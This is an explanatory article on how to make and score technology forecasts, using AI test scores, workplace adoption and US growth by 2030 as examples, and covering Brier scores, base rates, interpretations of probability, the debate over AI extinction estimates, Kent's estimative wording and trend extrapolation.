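# How likely are predictions about technology? Probability, base rates and forecasts about AI

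## The parts of a prediction and how forecasts are scored

Technology forecasting is the attempt to say in advance what machines will be able to do, how widely people will use them and what will change as a result. Some of its predictions are close to certain and others are little better than guesses. Take three claims about artificial intelligence, as they look in December 2026:

- AI models will score higher on tests of software engineering next year than they do now.
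- By 2030, most American office workers will use AI models every week.
- By 2030, the US economy will be growing by more than 5% a year.

Few people who follow the field would bet against higher test scores. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) reports that the best model earned 67.3% of the available credit on a new set of 100 programming tasks, so scores have plenty of room to rise. Weekly use by most office workers is plausible, since surveys already show use at work rising. Growth above 5% would be a sharp break with the past, because the average since 1947 is 3.1%, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Yet all three sentences say "will". To show the difference, a forecaster might attach 98%, 75% and 5% to them. Each number is a probability, a figure from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) that expresses how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Philosophers dispute whether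 one-off events have probabilities at all, but people can state them and compare them with what happens.

### Making a claim testable

A testable prediction has an event, a measure, a date and a probability. Many published forecasts lack at least one of these. When the grantmaker Open Philanthropy reviewed forecasts made ten or more years ahead, it found many that nobody could mark right or wrong. One from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 but didn't define how accurate they had to be. In contrast, a 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against measurements. Even the precise forecasts rarely came with a degree of confidence, which matters because a forecaster who is right half the time has done well if the stated confidence was 50% and badly if it was 90%.

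Discussion of AI has the same problem. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, contrasts the claim that AIs can never reason, which no event could refute, with the claim that no AI will ever beat a human at Go, which a single match was enough to refute.

Suppose somebody says that AI will supercharge the American economy by 2030. To score that prediction, we have to define "supercharge" as a specific event, such as economic growth above 5%. The 5% is a threshold, which turns a quantity into a binary question, meaning one that can only resolve as yes or no.

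The forecast also needs a measure, usually real gross domestic product (GDP), which is the economy's output adjusted for inflation. Statisticians publish its growth every quarter as an annual rate, meaning how much the economy would grow if that quarter's pace lasted a year. These rates vary widely. They rose from 0.1% at the start of 2025 to 4% one quarter later, fell to 0.2% at the end of that year and reached 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). One unusually strong quarter could cross 5% without much having changed, so the forecast should specify growth over a full calendar year.

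It should also specify which estimate counts. For that same third quarter, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gave 3.4%. About four weeks later, its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gave 4.3%. A bet on "above 4%" would have lost if settled on the October estimate but won if settled on the November one.

"By 2030" is ambiguous too. It could mean in 2030 itself, in any year up to then, or on average over the years between. A more precise version of the claim might be "There is a 5% probability that US real GDP for the calendar year 2030 will be more than 5% above that for 2029, according to the first full-year estimate that the Bureau publishes." This version no longer mentions AI, because GDP figures measure how much the economy grew but not why. Anyone who wants to forecast growth *caused by* AI has to say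 how they would determine that AI caused it.

A prediction about software test scores needs to name the test, because a forecaster who predicts only "higher scores" can choose a convenient test afterwards. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, became a standard test after its release in August 2024. In the six months to February 2026 the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons to distrust these figures. Of 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed, 59.4% had serious faults, and the leading models could recite some of the published answers. OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice, estimating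 that about 30% of the newer test's tasks were also broken. Models could still score 80.3% because the graders for some broken tasks accepted incomplete work.

Forecasters can also predict a quantity without choosing a single threshold. A percentile forecast gives several values and the chance that the outcome will fall below each one. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the length of software task that the best AI model would complete half the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours, a 50% chance of less than 24, and an 80% chance of less than about 40. By early March Cotra thought these numbers were much too low, because a model released in February had already reached an estimated 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader.

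That admission was possible because the figures had been written down. But the measure was becoming less reliable, because the test had so few long tasks that the range of uncertainty around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR, which runs the test, headed its next update with the warning that such capabilities "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A careful forecast therefore includes a fallback in case its measure becomes unreliable before the forecast date.

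### Calibration

A single probability forecast is hard to judge. If an event given a 90% chance doesn't happen, the estimate may have been poor, or this may have been the one case in ten. A set of many forecasts is easier to judge because we can check its calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. To use the figures in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, about 95% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 95% chance should happen, and about 7% of those given a 7% chance.

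Real forecasters often fail to meet this standard. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Glenn Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain fell on only about half of the occasions to which the forecasters had given 80% or more. It did rain more often when they gave higher probabilities, so their forecasts were informative, but they needed to shift their probabilities downwards.

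Conversely, always stating the average rate gives perfect calibration but no information. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) makes this point in general form. Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days, and a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every morning. Over the years, the forecasts match how often it rains, but they don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Similarly, if an investor is told that each of a hundred start-ups has a 10% chance of success, and ten succeed, the forecasts gave no indication of which ten.

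The constant forecaster lacks discrimination. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes this as consistently giving higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that do not. A good forecaster needs both discrimination and calibration. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, since, as Open Philanthropy remarks, anyone can get it by predicting fair coin tosses at 50%.

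### The Brier score

Brier's remedy was a single number that depends on both. For a binary question, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Here is how that compares with more cautious forecasts.

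| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Raising a forecast from 60% to 90% improves the score by 0.15 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.45 if it does not. The 90% forecast therefore scores better on average only if such events happen more than three times in four. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, uses the same two forecasts to show how overconfidence worsens scores. If it rains on one of two days, saying 90% both times gives an average score of 0.41, and saying 60% gives 0.26. Both are worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

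The squaring has a purpose. Suppose events of some kind happen with frequency *q*, and a forecaster gives each of them the probability *p*. The average score is then

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecast does not affect the last term. The other term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so a forecaster does best by reporting the frequency they expect, without making it more cautious or bolder. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. A simpler penalty, the gap between *p* and *o*, lacks this property, because a forecaster who believed in a 60% chance would do best by announcing 100%.

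Brier's own example puts the constant forecaster in their place. It rained on three of ten occasions, so saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on average. The actual forecasts, which varied from one occasion to the next, scored about 0.095. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the figures in the original paper, 0.42 and 0.19, are twice as large.) The improvement comes from discrimination, and the arithmetic can be laid out exactly:

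average Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always states the average rate. In the rain example, it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. That forecaster has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination. To beat 0.21, a forecaster must gain more from telling wet days from dry ones than they lose from miscalibrated probabilities.

A Brier score means little apart from the questions that produced it, because uncertainty varies with the questions. Lu tested AI models on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and the best of them, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.1352. That is better than the 0.149 a human crowd scored in one earlier study and worse than the 0.121 a crowd scored in another. Those crowds answered different questions, so neither comparison is strong evidence of how well o3 forecasts relative to people. Lu also compared models with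 expert forecasters, who answered some of the same questions and did better. That comparison is more informative, though the models in it are now well behind the best.

### Base rates and Bayes' rule

The average rate is a good starting point for a forecast, even though it makes a dull forecast by itself. A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. To find the base rate for the 5% claim about US growth, one would divide the number of years in which growth passed 5% by the total number of years. The 3.1% average is a different figure. Deciding which past cases are similar enough to count is often the hardest part.

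Evidence about the case at hand then moves the forecast away from the base rate, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. It is simplest in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so that 20% becomes 1 to 4:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 past workplace technologies reached most workers within five years, so the odds for a new one start at 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The new one then doubles its users in its first year. Of the 20 that succeeded, 12 had also doubled their users in the first year (60%), and so had 12 of the 80 that failed (15%). The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 15 = 4, and multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by 4 gives 1 to 1, or 50%. A direct count gives the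 same answer, since 24 of the past technologies doubled their users in the first year and 12 of those succeeded.

If only 2 in 100 had succeeded, the same evidence would have raised the probability from 2% to about 8%. People impressed by a demonstration tend to notice the likelihood ratio and forget the prior odds.

### Capability, adoption and economic effect

The three claims at the start differ in subject as well as in likelihood. Test scores concern capability, which is what a system can do. Weekly use concerns adoption, which is how many people use it and how much. Growth is an economic effect. People arguing about AI often confuse these, for example by offering a jump in test scores as proof that the economy is about to change. The jump is some evidence of that, but a good deal else has to happen before the economy changes.

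Estimates of AI adoption can vary with the question asked. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a national survey which found that 45.2% of employed American adults under 65 used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7% the previous November. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports on a different study, run with Gallup's help, which found that 28% of employees use AI at least weekly. Neither figure is specific to office workers, so neither could settle the claim about them.

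The survey in Nordqvist's report also estimated that people used generative AI for 6.3% of all working hours and that it saved time equal to 2.2% of all working hours. If people had put every saved hour into equally productive work, output would have been a little over 2% higher. That would be a one-time increase, whereas growth of 5% a year requires repeated gains of that kind.

One way to keep the subjects apart is to make conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one thing assuming another has happened. Someone might put 90% on models becoming able to do most office tasks by 2030, 60% on most firms using them that way if they can, and 10% on growth above 5% if most firms do. Multiplying these gives a 5.4% probability that all three happen. Two people who both arrive at about 5% may disagree about every step, and readers can see this only if both people give their separate probabilities.

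The probability of 5% growth is higher than this product, because the economy can also grow fast for other reasons, such as a rebound from a recession. AI can also affect GDP before it is widely used, because spending on AI equipment for new data centres adds to measured output even if the equipment has not yet saved anyone time. Econbrowser judged that this investment was making a big contribution to growth in the third quarter of 2026, and a more modest one after subtracting spending on imported goods.

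## Whether one-off events have probabilities

The year 2030 will happen only once, and US economic growth that year will either exceed 5% or not. Nobody can rerun the year a hundred times and count how often growth exceeds 5%. So it isn't obvious what a forecaster means by giving such fast growth a 20% chance.

### What the number could mean

On the frequency reading, a probability is a proportion. A coin's chance of heads is the number of heads in a series of tosses divided by the number of tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains that a coin tossed only once then has a chance of heads of either 0 or 1, however it is weighted. Some frequentists therefore imagine an infinite series of tosses and take the proportion of heads at which it would settle. Richard von Mises, who held a view of this kind, accepted that the phrase "probability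 of death" has "no meaning at all for us" when it refers to a single person. By the same logic it has no meaning for a million people either, since their number is finite. A proportion also depends on which group one counts, and every person belongs to many groups.

The propensity reading treats probability as a tendency of the physical situation. Karl Popper used it to interpret statements such as "this radium atom has a one-half chance of decaying within 1,600 years". It does give single events probabilities, but nobody can inspect the American economy's tendency to grow by 5%, and critics complain that the word "propensity" only relabels what it should explain. The reading also fits badly with Bayes' rule, which is often used to reason backwards from evidence to cause. A sick patient may have a tendency to test positive, but it is odd to say that a positive test has a tendency to have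 come from a sick patient. Forecasters need to reason backwards in this way whenever they ask what an early sign is evidence of.

On the degree-of-belief reading, a probability measures someone's confidence. Someone who gives an event a 20% probability regards 20 cents as a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. This works for one-off events, but the prices have to be consistent. Suppose someone prices a ticket on growth above 5% at 20 cents and a ticket on growth of 5% or less at 70 cents. An opponent can buy both for 90 cents and be certain of collecting a dollar. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and people whose probabilities obey the laws of probability are safe from it.

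Consistency alone is a weak test, though, because a person can be perfectly consistent and 99.9% sure of something absurd. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who did most to develop this reading, proposed a further test. If someone habitually judges yellow toadstools unwholesome, their confidence in that judgement should equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. This is called calibration, and it makes frequencies relevant again without requiring any event to repeat. An election in Kenya and a merger in Japan can each happen only once, but if a forecaster gave both a 20% chance, both can count towards the record of how often that forecaster's 20% predictions come true.

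So the most workable meaning of "a 20% chance" is a degree of belief that can be judged against the evidence. Everybody can be certain of a claim even when the evidence is against it, so an honest report of someone's confidence can still be a bad forecast.

### Futures without odds

Some economists have argued that the odds of some future events can't be known. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) began with cases where people can find the odds, either by calculation, as with a perfect die, or from records, as with fires in buildings. Champagne makers can't tell which bottles will burst, but they know roughly what proportion will, so they treat breakage as a fixed cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, however, has to rely on an estimate, because the decision is so nearly unique that there aren't enough similar ones to count. Knight called the measurable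 cases "risk" and the unmeasurable ones "uncertainty".

Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating probabilities about matters such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead or the obsolescence of a new invention. "We simply do not know," he wrote. He added that people have to act anyway, and so behave as if they had weighed every prospect by its probability.

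Both economists drew a less sharp line than these passages suggest. Knight described "all gradations" between insurance and a wholly unique judgement. Dow (2019) writes in *Risk and uncertainty* that Keynes also treated uncertainty as a matter of degree and measurable risk as a special case. Knight also noticed that when there are no similar events to compare, one can look instead at the same person's judgements in all sorts of situations. He thought that employers did this constantly, if informally, and forecasting tournaments do it with Brier scores.

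Others rejected the idea more directly. Ramsey (1922), replying to Keynes's earlier work, argued that a probability may be a number even if we lack the insight to work it out. Milton Friedman, in a passage that Mises Wire quotes, called Knight's distinction invalid because we may treat people as if they gave numerical probabilities to everything. That may describe how people choose, but it doesn't show that their probabilities are accurate. Anyone forced to bet on the price of copper in 2046 will name some odds. Experiments can test whether such odds contain information, at least where the answers arrive soon enough to check.

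### The argument over extinction

They may never arrive in a form that anyone can use. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction have the same defect, yet people cite them in debates about what governments should do. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to this. Their argument has roughly these steps:

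1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and beliefs that reasonable people can reject do not provide one.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by induction from past cases, by deduction from a trusted model, or by subjective judgement with a good record behind it.
3. Induction fails because no past cases are similar enough.
4. Deduction fails because nobody has an adequate theory.
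5. Subjective judgement fails because the estimates vary enormously and no record can show whose to trust.
6. Existing estimates therefore cannot justify costly policies, such as restricting the release of AI models that anyone may download and modify.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a spectrum in how well past events support inductive estimates of probability. Past tosses are an excellent guide to a coin. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the choice of data, which is accurate enough for an insurer. No country had left the euro as of 2015, but one could compare an exit with other withdrawals from international agreements. For extinction by AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent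 AI or lose control of it.

Deduction does work for one threat to humanity, asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Models of AI are not based on comparable physics. Several assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but even if that were right, it would not show whether people could control such an AI.

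Most of the evidence on subjective judgement comes from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%. Among superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, the median was 0.38% and three quarters gave 1% or less. Participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few had changed their minds.

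Past scores may not settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. This floor affects only forecasts of the rarest events, and because the Brier score squares errors, it worsens the average score by only about one three-millionth. Luck changes the score on a single question by about 0.3. If the two forecast different events, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better score.

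The figure of a trillion overstates the general problem. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would affect them almost equally, and by similar arithmetic about 80,000 questions would be enough. Only about 800 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%, and only those 800 would help distinguish the two forecasters. But nobody can collect 800 events that resemble human extinction, so the conclusion still holds for extinction.

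Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy. They do not object to extinction forecasts as an academic activity, and think such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus wrote in defence of the numbers that everybody makes claims about the future, including people who call a risk "negligible", and that a number is easier to understand and challenge. People can also use numbers to work out how they ought to respond to news. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at 10% and another at one in a million, and an AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the worried person had given such an attack an 80% chance, the attack can't raise their estimate above 12.5%. If the relaxed person had given it a 1% chance, they might have to multiply their estimate by as much as a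 hundred.

The reply's best example is a one-off event, Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The crowd's forecast rose from 34% on December 15 to 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11. On February 9, Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on February 24.

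This is good evidence that probabilities can be useful without an agreed set of similar cases, but weak evidence about extinction, because the invasion came within eleven weeks of the question and followed visible preparations. The reply also suggests trusting people who have been right about the recent pace of AI progress. Their record should carry some weight, but forecasting what AI can do is different from forecasting whether people will keep control of it.

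The reply's objection to the first step of the argument is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which raises the question of by how much. A decision to leave AI unrestricted depends on a judgement of the danger, just as a decision to restrict it does. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a political principle, and someone who thinks developers are endangering everyone else could reasonably put the burden on the developers.

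Much of the argument is weaker when applied to nearer-term claims about AI. Economists can start from decades of growth figures. Forecasts of test scores can be proved wrong within months, as Cotra's were, so forecasters can build up a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and regard forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects as more achievable and more meaningful.

Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about wording still fully applies. A Metaculus question gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but it defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy. The difficulty with rare events also remains for extreme probabilities. If one economist gives 20% growth in 2030 a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%, we are unlikely to learn from their records which of them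 is closer.

### Odds in words

People who avoid numbers still have to convey how likely they think something is. Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, describes how US intelligence analysts struggled with this in the 1950s and 1960s. He starts with an officer giving a briefing on aerial photographs. The officer says there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is as good as fact because the camera recorded it. The officer then says it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. This is about 90% likely, because the only aircraft on it are military and the buildings match those of known bases. The officer adds that it is "possible" the other country will lengthen the runways and use the field for strategic bombers. The terrain would allow it, but there is almost no evidence that it is planned, and the country's leaders may not have decided.

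Kent had learned to care about these words in March 1951, when an official estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". The head of the State Department's planning staff asked what odds the phrase stood for, and Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

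Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give each phrase a fixed meaning. Their first chart had eleven phrases, but they decided it drew finer distinctions than their evidence allowed. They settled on a chart with five phrases between certainty and impossibility.

| Wording | Probability | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
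| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

The chart has no term for some probabilities. A 15% chance, for example, is too high for "almost certainly not" and too low for "probably not". Kent also admitted that "improbable" makes a 30% chance sound much more negative than it should.

Kent kept the word "possible", with no adjective, for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds an analyst could not estimate. This leaves room for Knight's uncertainty, but officials disliked being told that something could not be estimated. When they insisted on figures for how a foreign power might divide nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist, the analysts produced tables and printed warnings over them in red, so that nobody would use the numbers without the warnings.

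Most of Kent's colleagues never adopted the chart, and vague wording kept causing misunderstandings. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018) that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. Their written advice to President Kennedy called it "a fair chance", which he took as encouraging. A number would have prevented that mistake, though people can also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called her outlook on AI optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

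### How fine the scale is

Kent assumed that the evidence could support only about five steps. Friedman and colleagues tested this kind of assumption on 888,328 forecasts. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made these forecasts in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions included who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election and whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. Keynes had thought political events of this kind were beyond calculation.

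The researchers scored the original percentages, made them coarser and scored them again. To imitate a vocabulary of seven phrases, they divided the scale into seven equal bins and moved each forecast to the middle of its bin. They also tried three bins, for low, moderate and high confidence, and two bins, for reports that only say "we judge that" something will happen. With two bins, 55% and 95% both became 75%. Even that is less coarse than rounding to yes or no. The average Brier score got worse after the rounding. It would have stayed the same or improved if the extra detail in the percentages had been noise.

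| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% worse | 5.9% worse | 15.0% worse |
| Trained groups | 3.3% worse | 17.8% worse | 48.6% worse |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% worse | 236.1% worse | 562.0% worse |
| Everyone | 1.9% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their scores were so close to zero that even a small change is a large percentage, and partly because a few questions raise the averages. On the median question, seven bins made superforecasters' scores 10.2% worse and two bins made them 141.7% worse. These losses are still serious, and they fell on the people whose forecasts were most worth having. For everyone else, using seven well-defined phrases would have reduced accuracy very little.

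The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 steps of probability, more than Kent's chart has but far fewer than the hundred in whole percentages. Most people seemed to sense this limit, since about three quarters of all the forecasts were multiples of five. Education and skill with numbers did not predict who could make finer distinctions once the researchers allowed for overall accuracy, but practice and an hour of training in probability did.

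Precision helped least at the ends of the scale. When the researchers moved only the forecasts in the lowest and highest of the seven bins to the middle of their bins, the median score across all forecasters improved slightly, by 0.5%, but superforecasters' scores got much worse. Most people who say 2% would therefore do about as well to say 7%, which is a reason to be careful with small probabilities from anyone without a track record.

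This evidence covers only the near future, since the volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed. The results held for both shorter and longer waits in the data, but none of the questions ran for many years, and Friedman and colleagues do not extend their findings to forecasts that do. Keynes's "we simply do not know" is therefore too strong for questions that close within months. The test does not settle whether it is also too strong for questions about 2030. It would be surprising if the difference between a 5% and a 50% chance of fast growth meant nothing that far ahead, but there is no comparable evidence that anyone can tell 5% from 8%.

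### Ranges of probability

A forecaster can give a range of probabilities instead of a single figure or no figure at all. *Imprecise Probabilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) gives the example of whether the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone who thinks 0.75 seems right may have no reason to prefer it to 0.75001. The usual model of a range is an imaginary committee inside one person's head. Each member holds a precise probability, and the range runs from the lowest to the highest. When evidence arrives, every member updates by Bayes' rule.

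In an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but many of the same people would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for blue fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. Both choices make sense if people can hold a range of probabilities. The probability of red is one third, but the probability of blue could be anywhere from zero to two thirds, and people may reasonably prefer the bet whose odds they know.

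A range can also show how much evidence lies behind a figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* describes a case from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin about tennis matches. In one match, the players are known to be evenly matched. In another, nobody has heard of either player. A forecaster might give each player a 50% chance of winning in both matches, though only the first forecast is based on knowledge of the players. A narrow range for the first match and a wide one for the second would show that difference.

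In the conditional forecast for the growth claim, the forecaster can give a range for each step. Suppose the ranges are 80–95% for capable models, 40–80% for wide use by firms and 5–20% for fast growth, instead of 90%, 60% and 10%. Multiplying the low ends gives 1.6%, and multiplying the high ends gives 15.2%. The earlier answer of 5.4% lies between them, but the range seems too wide to justify the decimal place.

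A range of "between 0 and 100%" can never be wrong, but it gives no information. The Brier score needs a single number, so a forecaster who wants a record still has to choose one. The ends of the range are also judgements, and 1.6% is no easier to defend than 5.4%. But a range can show whether the disagreement matters. A firm that would train its staff to use AI whether the probability was 1.6% or 15.2% doesn't need to settle on a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend that governments choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates of AI risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

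## What makes a technology prediction near-certain or uncertain

A forecaster who puts 98% on higher software test scores next year and 5% on US growth above 5% in 2030 should be able to explain the gap. Much of it comes down to four features of a prediction:

- whether it continues a measured trend or needs an invention
- how many separate things have to go right
- how much slack the date allows
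- how many people outside the laboratory have to change what they do

### Four features

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. It included the pervasive use of computers in business and human hibernation lasting months or years. Companies were already buying computers, which were getting cheaper and more capable, so the computing forecast required only that these trends continue. But nobody knew how to make a person hibernate. Forecasting an invention means guessing whether a solution exists and how long people will take to find it, usually with little evidence.

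The more conditions a prediction depends on, the less likely it is, because their probabilities multiply. Suppose somebody predicts that by 2030 most American hospitals will let AI read routine X-rays without a radiologist. The software has to be accurate enough, regulators have to approve it, insurers have to pay for it, hospitals have to buy it and doctors have to trust it. If each of these has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Ten independent conditions at 90% each give 35%.

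The steps in a real prediction are rarely independent. Regulators are more likely to approve accurate software, and hospitals are more likely to buy software that insurers will pay for. Each later step therefore needs a probability that assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. If accuracy has an 80% chance and each later step then has a 95% chance, the overall probability is 65%, about twice as high. A forecaster who splits a prediction into many steps and treats them as independent can make almost anything look unlikely.

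A prediction is more likely to come true if there are several ways for it to happen. If five laboratories each have an independent 20% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Higher AI test scores are a safe prediction partly because any one developer can set the new record.

A later deadline can only make a prediction that something will happen *by* a certain date more likely to come true. If an invention has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, the chance that it has arrived is 41% after five years, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty. A small difference in the deadline can decide a bet. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 1, 2020, and won by one month. Predicting the exact year of an event is harder, because an early arrival also makes the forecast wrong.

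Finally, a laboratory can raise a test score on its own, but most effects on the economy require millions of people to change their habits, and even useful technologies have often spread slowly. Kahn and Wiener's list also included the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. The explosives already existed, but governments and people living nearby would have had to accept their use. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that judges later rated this forecast among the four worst on the list, along with two versions of human hibernation.

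### Following a trend

Trend extrapolation means predicting that a measured quantity will keep changing at its past rate. Because a trend may not last, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how often such forecasts would have worked. They collected yearly costs for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. For every possible starting year, they measured each technology's average change in cost over the previous five years and projected it forward for up to 20 years. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the real costs.

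Their model treats each year's change in cost, as a rough percentage, as the technology's average change plus a random surprise. The surprises are permanent, so a price that falls unusually far one year starts the next year from the lower level. If *m* is the number of past changes used to measure the trend, the average squared error of a forecast *t* years ahead grows in proportion to

*t* + *t*²/*m*

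The *t* term comes from surprises that accumulate, and the *t*²/*m* term comes from measuring the trend slightly wrongly, an error the forecast repeats every year. With five past changes, the typical error at ten years is five times the error at one year, and at twenty years it is nine times.

The actual errors grew at about this rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the simple formula predicted, because good and bad runs tended to persist. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this and then forecast the price of solar panels, which had been falling by about 10% a year and stood at $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their corrected formula gives the following forecasts, in 2013 dollars.

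| Year | Central forecast | 95% range | Chance of a price below 2013's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 | 74% |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 | 86% |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 | 92% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 | 95% |

The further ahead a forecast looks, the harder it is to predict the exact price, but the easier it is to predict whether the price will have fallen. In a single year, an ordinary surprise can outweigh a 10% fall, but over 17 years the falls add up faster than the surprises. In 2013, "solar panels will be cheaper in 2030" was therefore a safer prediction than "solar panels will be cheaper next year", although a forecast of the exact price in 2030 would have been close to a guess.

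These results probably make trends look somewhat more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They chose which to drop using each technology's whole history, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Someone who extrapolates a promising trend today may have picked one that is about to stop. Even the technologies they kept tended to improve a little more slowly than predicted at the longest horizons.

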